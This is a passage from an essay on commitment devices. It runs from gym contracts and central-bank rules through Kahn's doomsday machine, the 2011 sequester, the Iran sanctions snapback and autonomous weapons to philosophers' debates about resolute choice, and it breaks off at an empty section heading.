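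In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalised them for going too rarely, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted it also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often, which would not help them overcome laziness. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Some of the apparent demand for self-binding is therefore confusion, or reluctance to refuse an offer. These findings count against any simple forecast that people who distrust themselves will hand their decisions to machines, because many do not see the need and those who do may set the machine wrongly.

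### When the rope is for somebody else

Elster at first treated constitutions as Odysseus's ropes on the scale of a country, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he took much of this back. A constitution may be one group's attempt to restrain another, or one generation's attempt to restrain the next. He discussed the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind others and never themselves, which he thought overstated but not far wrong. This difference affects how one should judge a commitment, because a later generation, unlike Odysseus, did not agree to be bound.

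A ruling group sometimes has good reason to bind itself. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a working-class majority that controls the government and could seize capitalists' wealth. The majority might rationally adopt a constitution that forbids this, because capitalists who feel safe will save and invest more, which raises wages. The power it gives up would have been worth little, since capitalists who expected confiscation would not have built up much wealth to seize.

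That example comes from Kydland and Prescott's paper on government policy in general. They found that a government can be as inconsistent as Strotz's spender even when its goals never change, it shares those goals with its citizens and it understands the economy perfectly. Suppose nobody ought to build on a certain flood plain, because protecting the houses would cost too much. Once people have built there, though, the best policy is to put up dams. People foresee this, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, nobody would live there and no dams would be needed.

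The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when they won the Nobel prize, describes a similar problem with taxes. Once people have saved, a tax on capital can no longer discourage that saving, so a government that needs enough revenue will take all the income from capital before it raises taxes on labour. People who foresee this save nothing. The government then has to raise all its revenue from labour, and everyone is worse off than under a moderate tax on both.

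A rule can work better than discretion because it fixes policy before people act. In the flood plain example, refusing to build dams helps only if the government commits to it before people decide where to live, and a government with discretion chooses afterwards. Before 1977, as the economist Stanley Fischer pointed out, the case for rules lacked an answer to the objection that a central bank with discretion could always adopt any good policy, which made discretion seem at least as good as any rule.

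### The inflation example

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. One reason could be that firms and workers agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. A central bank that wants to reduce unemployment can therefore gain from surprise inflation.

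A simplified version gives the central bank a loss of

½*aπ*² − *b*(*π* − *πᵉ*)

where *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is the inflation that people expect. The first term is the harm from inflation, and *a* measures how serious it is. The second is the benefit from a surprise, and *b* measures how much each point is worth. The bank wants the loss to be as low as possible, and a negative loss is a gain.

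With discretion, the bank chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats *πᵉ* as fixed. An extra point of inflation then adds *aπ* to the bank's loss and subtracts *b* from it, so the bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at *π* = *b*/*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, it chooses inflation of 2. The table shows its loss in each case.

| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
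|---|---|---|
| Bank delivers 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bank delivers 2 | −2 | 2 |

Whatever people expect, the bank does better by delivering inflation of 2. People can work this out, so they expect 2. Inflation then surprises no one, employment does not rise, and the bank's loss is 2. If a binding rule held inflation at 0, people would expect 0 and the loss would be 0. The bank cannot get this result just by promising it, because if people believed the promise, the bank would gain by breaking it.

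The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that policymakers who care more about unemployment end up with more inflation and no less unemployment. A higher *b* in the table gives the bank more reason to create surprise inflation, so people expect more inflation. Like the driver who gives up her steering wheel, the bank gains by losing an option, but the people it has to convince are not its opponents, since they would also prefer zero inflation.

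### From reputation to a currency board

Because a central bank deals with the same public every year, concern for its reputation can partly replace a formal rule, as Barro and Gordon (1983) found in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. Suppose that after any broken promise people expect inflation of 2 for a year and then trust the bank again. If the bank gives next year's losses 90 percent of the weight of this year's, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.1. If it gives them half the weight, the figure is about 0.7. Reputation therefore works worst for the governments that most need restraint, those thinking about the next election.

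Kydland and Prescott preferred rules, and wanted them to be simple so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The delay would act as the commitment, because the public would know about any change two years before it applied.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed delegating monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. In the example, if the banker behaves as though *a* were 4, she chooses inflation of 0.5, and the loss by society's own standard falls from 2 to 0.125. She needs no rule, since she is doing what she wants. But the government that appoints her must not interfere, so the commitment now depends on the law that protects her from dismissal.

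Since the early 1990s, many governments have adopted a version of this remedy by making their central banks more independent and giving them clearer goals, usually stable prices. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research. Comparisons across countries and over time support the claim that such institutions lower inflation without raising average unemployment, but they cannot settle it, because a country whose voters hate inflation is likely to have both low inflation and an independent central bank.

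A currency board leaves much less to anyone's judgement. It issues local money only in exchange for foreign currency, at a fixed rate, so the amount of money depends on how much foreign currency people bring in. Argentina adopted something close to this in 1991, when a law fixed the peso at one dollar. Inflation fell from above 2,000 percent in 1990 to near zero by 1996. In 1999, while Argentina was in recession, Brazil, a major trading partner, devalued its currency, and Argentina could not follow. The government gave up the fixed rate in January 2002, after a run on the banks, and within months the peso had lost more than two-thirds of its value. The commitment had prevented an earlier, less damaging adjustment and still failed in the crisis.

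### Friedman's computer

Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of monetary rules, wanted to go further and remove the central bankers. In an interview published by the Cato Institute, he said he had "for many years, been in favor of replacing the Fed with a computer" that would print a specified number of dollars each year.

Friedman explained himself more fully in one of his last interviews, which the economist Greg Mankiw quotes at length in *Mac or PC?* (2007). He suggested that the computer might increase the quantity of money by 3 to 5 percent a year. He conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but he thought this would be rare and that the program would prevent any major inflation or depression. He objected to a system whose performance "depends so much on the quality of the people who are put in charge".

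Friedman's original case for rules, from 1948, was that nobody knew enough about the timing and size of monetary policy's effects to use discretion well. Kydland and Prescott noted that their own argument was different. By the 1980s Friedman had added a second reason, the self-interest of central bankers. In *Monetary Policy Structures* (1984), he told members of Congress that he had been mistaken to spend years trying to persuade central bankers to adopt the right rule. If the Federal Reserve had followed his advice, he said, it would have become a modest accounting agency that might as well have been a computer, and nobody would have called its chairman the second most important person in the country. The officials therefore had no interest in adopting such a policy, and he thought they could easily persuade themselves that it was bad for the country.

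Friedman's ideal by then was to remove discretion by freezing the total of banknotes and bank reserves, preferably through a constitutional amendment. Elster's revised view fits this proposal well, because central bankers would not choose to bind themselves to Friedman's computer. Citizens would have to impose it on them, and Friedman did not expect that to happen without a crisis. If he was right about central bankers' motives, automation is likely to meet resistance, since the people who would have to install the machine are often the ones who would lose power to it.

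Friedman also described how officials can get round a rule when they choose how to measure compliance with it. In 1975 Congress required the Federal Reserve to announce targets for money growth a year ahead. Friedman said the Fed responded by using several definitions of money, so that it could shift from one to another, and by allowing "base drift", which means starting each new target from wherever the money stock has ended up, so that past misses no longer count.

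### What a fixed rule cannot foresee

The main objection to simple rules is that they leave no way to respond to events nobody planned for. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a rule that fixes inflation or the exchange rate may be worse than discretion, because output would fluctuate too much.

An extension of the inflation example shows this. Suppose *b*, the value of a surprise, is 0 in four years out of five and 10 in the fifth, when a crisis strikes after firms and workers have agreed wages. Its average is still 2. A bank with discretion chooses inflation of 0 in normal years and 10 in a crisis. People cannot tell which kind of year is coming, so they expect the average inflation rate, 2. The bank's loss is 0 in a normal year and −30 in a crisis, for an average of −6. The fixed rule still gives 0, so discretion now does better. In this model, discretion does better whenever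 the standard deviation of *b* is larger than its average.

A better rule would depend on the circumstances. If it set inflation at −2 in normal years and 8 in a crisis, people would expect 0 on average, and the average loss would be −8, better than either alternative. *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules* (Barro, 1982) distinguishes such fully contingent rules from simple ones, which anchor expectations but give up some useful flexibility. But somebody has to write the contingent rule in advance for every kind of crisis, and it also needs somebody to certify which kind of year it is.

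Friedman's 1984 testimony illustrates the difficulty. Money had grown faster in 1982 and 1983 than at any time since the war, which on his theory should have led to high inflation. But new regulations had allowed banks to offer more attractive accounts, and by his estimate people wanted to hold about 11 percent more money as a result. He therefore took 8 percent off the money figures before forecasting that inflation would reach 6 to 8 percent by the end of the year. Consumer prices rose by about 4 percent in 1984 and again in 1985, so his forecast was too high even after he had used his judgement to correct the figures. A computer that increased the money supply by 3 to 5 percent a year would have made no such correction, and spending would have weakened when people decided to hold so much more money.

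Critics also point to financial crashes. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, noted that the stock market fell 22.6 percent on a single day in October 1987, almost twice the worst one-day fall of 1929. It credited the Federal Reserve with preventing a depression by flooding the money markets with cash and pressing banks to keep lending. Nobody can know whether a depression would have followed without the Fed's intervention. Friedman could answer that the Fed had the same discretion in the early 1930s and failed to use it. He was more worried about the worst central bankers than about the fact that a fixed program would not have matched the best ones.

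Friedman softened his position somewhat in a Wall Street Journal article of January 2006, excerpted in *Milton Friedman on Greenspan's legacy* (2007). He wrote that he preferred rigid rules partly because central banks had repeatedly failed to keep prices stable. Alan Greenspan, who had just finished eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve, had shown that they could. Friedman still answered yes when his interviewer asked about the computer, but by then central banks had achieved low inflation with people in charge.

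Kydland and Prescott also made an exception for emergencies, but otherwise wanted the rules to be hard to change. This leaves open who declares an emergency. Whoever has that power can suspend the rule, and the public has to guess when they will be tempted to use it.

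## Why a machine can hold a commitment that a person cannot

Someone can still undo almost any commitment, so an opponent deciding how seriously to take one will want to know who could undo it and what they would lose by doing so. Both depend on what holds the commitment.

| Holder | Who can still change the decision | What changing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The person who made the threat or promise | Others believe him less next time |
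| Contract | The parties to it, if they all agree | A payment to whoever would collect the penalty |
| Emotion | The person, once he calms down | Little, apart from the wait |
| Human delegate | The delegate, or the principal who instructs him | The delegate's fee or job, and the time needed to reach him |
| Legal trigger | The legislature or council that created it | A new vote, and the consent of anyone with a veto |
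| Machine | Its owner, if it has an off switch | Almost nothing with a switch within reach; without one, nobody can change the decision at any price |

### Reputation, contracts and anger

A negotiator who stakes his reputation on a demand can still drop it. Schelling points out that this kind of pledge works only if an audience knows both what the negotiator first demanded and what he finally accepted. It also favours whoever has more negotiations ahead. A union that deals with many firms can argue that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with the others, but a firm with one plant and one union can't make that argument. The firm can still make it easier for the union to back down by replacing part of the wage claim with fringe benefits, which are hard to compare with the original demand.

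A contract adds a penalty, but as the house buyer's bet showed, an opponent may be able to buy off whoever would collect it. Schelling imagined firms that specialised in holding such claims. Their business would depend on never renegotiating, so no single bargain would be worth enough to make them give way. He also suggested, not very seriously, that the first driver to be fully and visibly insured against all consequences of an accident could win every contest for the right of way. That driver would have no reason to avoid a crash, and the other driver could not copy him because no company would then insure the other driver.

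Emotions can commit a person to a threat or promise without an outside party to enforce it. In an example from the economist Robert Frank, repeated in the British magazine Prospect, a farmer wants to stop his neighbour's cattle from straying into his wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so the neighbour can ignore a threat to sue if he thinks the farmer is calculating, but a farmer with a known temper might sue anyway. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's general claim that anger makes people punish cheats even at their own expense, and guilt restrains them when they would gain by cheating. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar case in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), a year before Frank's book was published.

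Psychologists have since begun to test the theory, as Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an experiment in which participants decided how much money to offer someone who could reject the offer. They saw a written threat and a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. Participants offered more if the face was angry when the demand was for 70 percent, but the face made no difference when the threat was to reject anything less than half, which was believable anyway.

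Anger therefore seems to help most when a threat is otherwise doubtful. But people calm down, and some can fake anger. The theory behind these experiments is also disputed. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a critical review, rejects the game-theoretic model that Frank relied on and examines how much of his account holds without it.

### Hiring someone else to refuse

Schelling saw two ways an agent can strengthen a commitment. The agent may have visible instructions that are hard to change, as with the house buyer whose board could not meet again for months, or it may have incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling mentioned proposals for "nuclear sharing" as an attempt to apply the same idea to deterrence by giving the weapons to those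 most determined to retaliate.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzes what happens when two competing firms both use agents in this way. Each firm's owner cares only about profit but can pay the manager partly for sales revenue. A manager on such a contract will produce more, and a rival manager who knows about the contract will produce less to avoid oversupplying the market.

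Suppose the price is 40 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each owner can tell their manager to maximise either profit or a score that weights profit at 0.4 and sales revenue at 0.6. The table shows firm A's profit, then firm B's.

| | B rewards profit only | B rewards sales too |
|---|---|---|
| A rewards profit only | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| A rewards sales too | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

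Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, so both do it and each earns 72 instead of 100. If the firms instead sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner discourages sales so that the manager will keep the price high. The rival raises its price in response, and both firms gain at their customers' expense.

An owner could instead order the manager to produce a fixed amount. Fershtman and Judd note that nothing a rival does will then change the manager's output. But the manager also can't respond to changes in demand that the owner does not see. An owner in an uncertain market will want a manager with some freedom to react, and rivals can exploit that freedom. A machine's designer faces the same choice between a simple rule that nobody can influence and a flexible one that opponents can learn to manipulate.

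The evidence that firms really use managers' pay in this way is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested such a model against actual pay and did not confirm its predictions. One possible reason is that the theory requires each manager to know the rival's contract. Fershtman and Judd thought this requirement reasonable because contracts rarely change and managers would learn about them over time.

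### Secret instructions and second thoughts

Delegation is a much weaker deterrent if the contract is secret. Suppose Anna hires a chauffeur and privately orders him to go straight whatever happens. Ben cannot see the order, so it gives him no reason to swerve. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts outsiders can't observe do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract exists that solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and if the agent has the same preferences over income and effort as his employer. Katz added that these conditions typically fail. Terms that an employer writes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may then commit the agent as a side effect.

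An opponent may also be able to guess an agent's instructions from the fact that someone hired one. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. Without an agent, the responder would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder could hire an agent who gets paid only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer can see the contract, he offers $5. If he can see only that there is an agent, he may still reason that nobody would pay an agent to accept $1. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the responder will therefore hire the agent and get the $5, provided the agent costs less than the $4 gain. They assume that the responder cannot change the contract once play begins.

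Without that assumption, the threat may fail. Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* examines a firm that wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. Suppose the firm gets 10 if the newcomer stays out, 4 if they share the market, and 1 if it fights a price war, which would also hurt the newcomer. The firm would rather share than fight, so its threat is empty. It therefore signs a contract to pay a third party 4 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would now leave it with nothing, so it would fight, and the newcomer should stay away.

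But if the newcomer enters anyway, the firm can offer the third party 1 to cancel the contract, and the third party should accept, because it would get nothing from a price war. The firm then shares the market and keeps 3, more than the 1 it would get by fighting. The newcomer foresees this and enters. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that such a contract can support the threat only if something obstructs renegotiation. For example, the third party may distrust the firm's offer because it doesn't know the firm's true costs.

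### Kahn's doomsday machine

A machine that nobody could instruct or pay to stop would prevent renegotiation. Herman Kahn described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would build a device that could destroy all human life, and might bury it thousands of feet underground. Hundreds of sensors around the country would send data to a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would automatically kill himself and his population.

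Kahn used the machine to show where the strategic thinking of his time led. He distinguished between deterring a direct attack, other extreme provocations and minor provocations. He wrote that the machine would seem "ideal" for deterring a direct attack, apart from the danger of coding errors. He imagined a second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, for deterring the two kinds of provocation. Its computer would follow world affairs, and the United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world.

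According to the Hudson Institute compendium of his work, Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first three, and it would have cost only about a fifth of annual US defence spending at the time. But a coding error could end the world, and no one could control the machine once it was running. Kahn wrote that if deterrence failed, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

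Two items on Kahn's list conflict, because a deterrent that somebody can call off is controllable but not inexorable. Kahn did not think that replacing the computer with human decision-makers would resolve the conflict, because no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals power over all human life. He thought that most leaders would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine.

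He was more worried about what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which the two sides automatically destroy each other if deterrence fails. It had many of the same faults in a milder form, but policymakers found it less bizarre because the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for automation rests on four premises.

1. A threat that would hurt the person who carries it out works only if he will have no discretion when the time comes.
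2. People keep some discretion, even after they have sworn an oath, signed a contract or hired an agent.
3. A machine can act without discretion. It can respond quickly when a condition is met, and neither pleading nor the cost of acting will stop it.
4. Rivals who face such a machine are under pressure to adopt one too.

If all four are true, commitments should move from people to machines.

A threat can work even if the person making it could still choose not to carry it out. In chicken, a driver should swerve if the crash would be bad enough, even if he largely doubts the other driver's commitment. Threats of catastrophe therefore need less credibility than other threats, but they are harder to believe because the person making them would suffer too. A machine is most useful when an opponent would otherwise put the chance of retaliation very close to zero.

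People keep the discretion to back down, but they don't always use it. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that communicating a threat affects the beliefs and emotions of the people involved, and can change behaviour a great deal where the standard analysis predicts no effect. In the experiment, threats made costly punishment more common and deterred the other player, partly through anger. Some human arrangements, such as Odysseus's deafened crew, also leave little room for second thoughts. Still, an opponent may be unsure whether a person will carry out a threat, which gives him a reason to test it.

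A machine's advantages depend on how well its designer can specify the condition for acting. Sensors can count five nuclear explosions, but the computer in Kahn's second machine would have to judge whether a foreign government had broken a rule, and governments often disagree about that. When the condition is a simple number, a machine may do better than a person, since a program can hold to any figure. Schelling thought it hard to imagine a person committing firmly to an odd figure such as $2.07 and a fraction of a cent, because nothing makes it a natural place to stop.

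Machines may also be able to show each other what they will do more easily than people can. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that future computer systems could be much better at letting one another see their inner workings and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. This matters most for programs that read each other.

Complete rigidity has drawbacks even when both parties are machines. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, note that contracts between automated negotiators had traditionally been binding and made no allowance for later events. Because listing every contingency in a contract is often impractical, they proposed contracts with adjustable levels of commitment, in which a party can withdraw by paying a penalty fixed in advance. The designers of an automatic system may therefore choose to include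 a way out, so that the system can still be stopped when there is a good reason to stop it.

The premise about rivals is the weakest for chicken itself. If Anna has already thrown away her steering wheel, Ben gains nothing by throwing away his, and should swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, but no reason to copy a commitment the other has already made. In Fershtman and Judd's model of competition over output, by contrast, each owner gains by distorting the manager's incentives even after the rival has done so.

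Kahn thought that if the United States built a doomsday machine, the Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the two governments would race to publish their lists of forbidden acts. The lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first rule on each would probably be that the other side must not build a doomsday machine. Yet he expected neither government to start this race. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for the device, but he found that everyone rejected it. Apart from moral objections, he thought this was mainly because both countries had much to lose and were fairly satisfied with the status quo. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system, but it was not a doomsday machine.

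### Two triggers written into law

Legal triggers are a practical test of the argument, because they are meant to make a consequence automatic without using a machine. In August 2011, after a dispute over the federal debt limit, the United States Congress passed the Budget Control Act. The act created a committee, with six members from each party, to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic spending cuts, known as the sequester, would begin in January 2013. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, to give both parties a reason to compromise.

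On 21 November 2011 the committee announced that it had failed. Congress then delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the amount for 2013 from about $109 billion to about $85 billion. The cuts began on 1 March 2013. In April, when unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, Congress passed a law in less than a week that let the aviation agency move money to keep them at work. That December Congress restored $63 billion of spending over the next two years, and further deals in 2015, 2018 and 2019 raised the limits for the remaining years.

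The sequester took effect without forcing a deal, partly because many politicians in each party preferred the cuts to the concessions that a deal would have required. In chicken, a player who prefers crashing to swerving goes straight even if the other player's threat is credible, so credibility was not the only problem. The delay also weakened the threat. More than a year and a national election separated the committee's deadline from the first cuts, so each party could hope to rewrite the law on better terms. President Obama threatened to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts, but Congress and the president could always change them by passing an ordinary law.

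The snapback of United Nations sanctions on Iran was harder to undo. When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement in July 2015, it agreed to lift its earlier sanctions, but Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the agreement. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, however, if a participant notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote.

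France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's fifteen votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, about three weeks before the snapback power was due to expire.

The procedure worked as intended, but only its middle part was automatic. Someone first had to decide to start it. Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits since 2019, and the Europeans waited six years. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone the snapback if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. The right to start the process had also been disputed. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the agreement two years before, claimed it could still trigger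 the snapback. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected, and the Council took no action.

Governments also have discretion at the end of the process. A resolution can make the legal obligation return automatically, but governments still have to enforce the sanctions by inspecting cargo and freezing bank accounts. Iran, Russia and China rejected the 2025 snapback as invalid.

The two cases support part of the argument for automation. Congress could undo the sequester because both parties came to want relief from it. The snapback held because its opponents could not stop it without the consent of governments that wanted the sanctions back. Both outcomes depended on who had the power to cancel the commitment rather than on a machine.

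### Speed is a separate reason to automate

Armed forces also automate decisions because people are too slow. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against missiles. Waiting for a sailor to approve each shot could be fatal, so the crew can set the gun to find and fire at missiles automatically. Leys describes an argument that, as combat gets faster, people will be unable to react in time, making a human supervisor irrelevant or even dangerous.

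The Phalanx does not solve a commitment problem. The crew wants to shoot down the missile both before and during the attack, and nobody doubts that it would if it could. Automation would protect the ship even if the enemy knew nothing about it, whereas a doomsday machine deters only if the enemy knows it exists. The crew also loses nothing by being able to turn the gun off when there is no danger, but an off switch may defeat the purpose of a machine meant to make a threat credible.

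An opponent has to be able to predict what a commitment device will do. But Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon, so military systems will always be somewhat unpredictable. A machine that is good for fighting may therefore be poorly suited to making clear threats.

The pressure to copy a rival's automation is stronger when its purpose is speed. A driver can swerve when another driver commits to going straight, but a ship's crew that is too slow to stop a missile has no such option. Payne writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that there will be pressure to automate if both sides' systems can move faster than a human decision-maker. Leys adds that a growing advantage from moving first gives governments an incentive to develop automated weapons before thinking through the strategic consequences.

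A government that adopts a system for speed may still commit itself by accident. Payne imagines a machine that can escalate a conflict by itself and whose owner cannot intervene after switching it on. Using such a machine has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel in chicken, whatever the owner intended. But an opponent who thinks people are still in charge may press on, expecting them to back down, and the owner then bears the risk of a commitment without the benefit.

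### The off switch and the designer

Suppose Anna turns on an autopilot that will hold the car straight, instead of throwing away her steering wheel, and keeps a switch that returns control to her. Ben knows she would use the switch if he kept going straight, so the autopilot is no more credible than an oath.

The switch matters less if it might not work in time. If Ben keeps going straight, he wins when Anna regains control and crashes when she doesn't. The odds are the same as for a driver whose missing wheel might go unnoticed, so Ben should swerve if he thinks the switch has more than about an 18 percent chance of failing. A machine can therefore add credibility even with an off switch, but only if the switch is unreliable, slow or hard to reach. If Ben goes straight anyway, the chance that the switch fails is also Anna's chance of crashing.

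Anna would be safest if she had a secret switch and Ben believed there was none. Ben can work this out too, so he has reason to doubt her when she says she cannot intervene. Katz's problem of secret contracts therefore applies to machines as well. To convince an opponent, an owner might have to let him inspect the system, and a government is unlikely to allow that for its most important weapons. The inspection would also have to cover more than the switch, because anyone who can update the program, cut the machine's power or feed false data to its sensors may be able to stop it.

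Even a machine that nobody can stop carries out decisions that somebody made earlier. The designer of Kahn's machine would have to choose how many explosions should trigger it. A threshold of one would make a fatal accident more likely, but if the threshold were five, an enemy who knew this could set off four bombs without triggering the machine. The designer would also have to decide what should count as a nuclear explosion and what the computer should do if some sensors stopped sending data. Automation moves these choices from the leader in the crisis to people working years earlier, who have more time to think but know less about the circumstances. An opponent who can no longer plead with the leader has a reason to influence or deceive the designers instead.

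The designers of a system that learns its own strategies may not know what it will do. Leys points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go player in 2017. By playing against itself, it developed strategies that experts found utterly foreign. A weapon built in a similar way might adopt a first-strike strategy that its commanders had never foreseen. The commanders could not then tell an opponent which actions would be safe, so the opponent would not know how to avoid an attack.

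## Whether a resolute person needs the machine

The case for automation depends on the assumption that a person who can still back down probably will. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a rational person can decide today to carry out a threat or keep to a plan, and then do it tomorrow even though by then she would prefer something else. If they are right, Anna could win at chicken with the steering wheel still in her hands, and someone who distrusts his later wishes could resolve not to follow them instead of binding himself.

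### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Making up one's mind may be harder than it sounds. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It cannot rely on a bluff, because spies or leaks would probably give it away. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The country knows in advance that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

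Kavka drew three conclusions that sound absurd at first. First, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention will probably prevent the attack and then nobody gets hurt. Second, a rational and good person cannot form that intention, since she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Third, she can do the right thing only by corrupting herself, perhaps through re-education that makes her vengeful enough to mean the threat.

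These conclusions depend on Kavka's premise that people should do whatever has the best expected results when that is needed to prevent a disaster involving serious injustice. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to intend a wrong can reject the argument, but must then accept a much greater risk of attack. Kavka thought few real situations would fit his description, because bluffing is usually a promising option.

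In his other example, from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You can then decide not to drink the toxin and still keep the money. This example involves no threat, opponent or moral problem.

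A million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking the toxin can't help you, and you already know this tonight. You also can't intend to drink it while planning to change your mind, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it. Kavka argues that an intention rests on reasons for doing the act itself, so people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

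You could give yourself a real reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, or by signing away your fortune to a political party you dislike if you don't. That would solve the problem, so the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka adds that promising yourself to drink would help if you were one of the strange people who never release themselves from such promises.

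In deterrence, a defender may use outside help. Kavka lists three kinds of agent to whom a defender can hand over retaliation: people known to be eager to punish, machines programmed to retaliate, and the defender's own altered future self. Building a machine avoids the difficulty about intentions because the builder never has to intend to retaliate. It is an ordinary act, done because it makes an attack less likely.

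A machine would not win you the million dollars, because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind. If you set up a pump to force the toxin down your throat, you would expect to be ill but would not intend to drink. But Ben only cares whether Anna's car will turn. Her state of mind is useful to him as evidence of that, and a missing steering wheel is better evidence.

### The case for resolve

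The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Suppose Anna keeps her steering wheel but resolves to go straight whatever happens, and Ben can see that she means it. If he still fails to give way one time in a hundred, she gets 0.89 on average. If Ben knew that she would swerve at the last moment, he would go straight and she would get −1, so she does better by being resolute.

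The difficult case is the one time in a hundred when Ben keeps coming. Anna would then lose 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight. On Gauthier's view she should go straight, because her rational plan requires it. A driver who would swerve at this point never had the intention to go straight, and so could not have gained from it.

Edward McClennen made a more general case for what he called resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person adopts the best plan and follows it, even when she would choose differently if she were starting over. Under Strotz's consistent planning, the filmgoer settled for an acceptable film because she knew she would not wait for the great one. A resolute filmgoer would wait for the great film without having to buy a ticket in advance.

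In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou examines two kinds of argument for it. The first is that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. The second is that a person's way of deliberating should be judged as a whole, so she may act against a present preference if a beneficial method of deliberation requires it.

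In one of Andreou's examples, a worker wants to have saved enough for retirement by the end of her career but prefers, each payday, that her later selves do the saving. If she acts on that preference every time, she retires with nothing. A device that sets the money aside automatically would help, but if she can rationally keep to a plan, the device may be "a needlessly roundabout route". Andreou suggests that people might then need devices only to make up for irresoluteness that is itself irrational. A habitual procrastinator may also put off setting up the device.

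This case for resolve is most convincing when following the plan achieves its purpose, as when a worker who keeps saving gets her pension. It helps Odysseus less, because the song will take away his power to keep a resolution. Many real people are in his position to some degree, and a theory about what fully rational people can do will not help them resist.

### Judging each act separately

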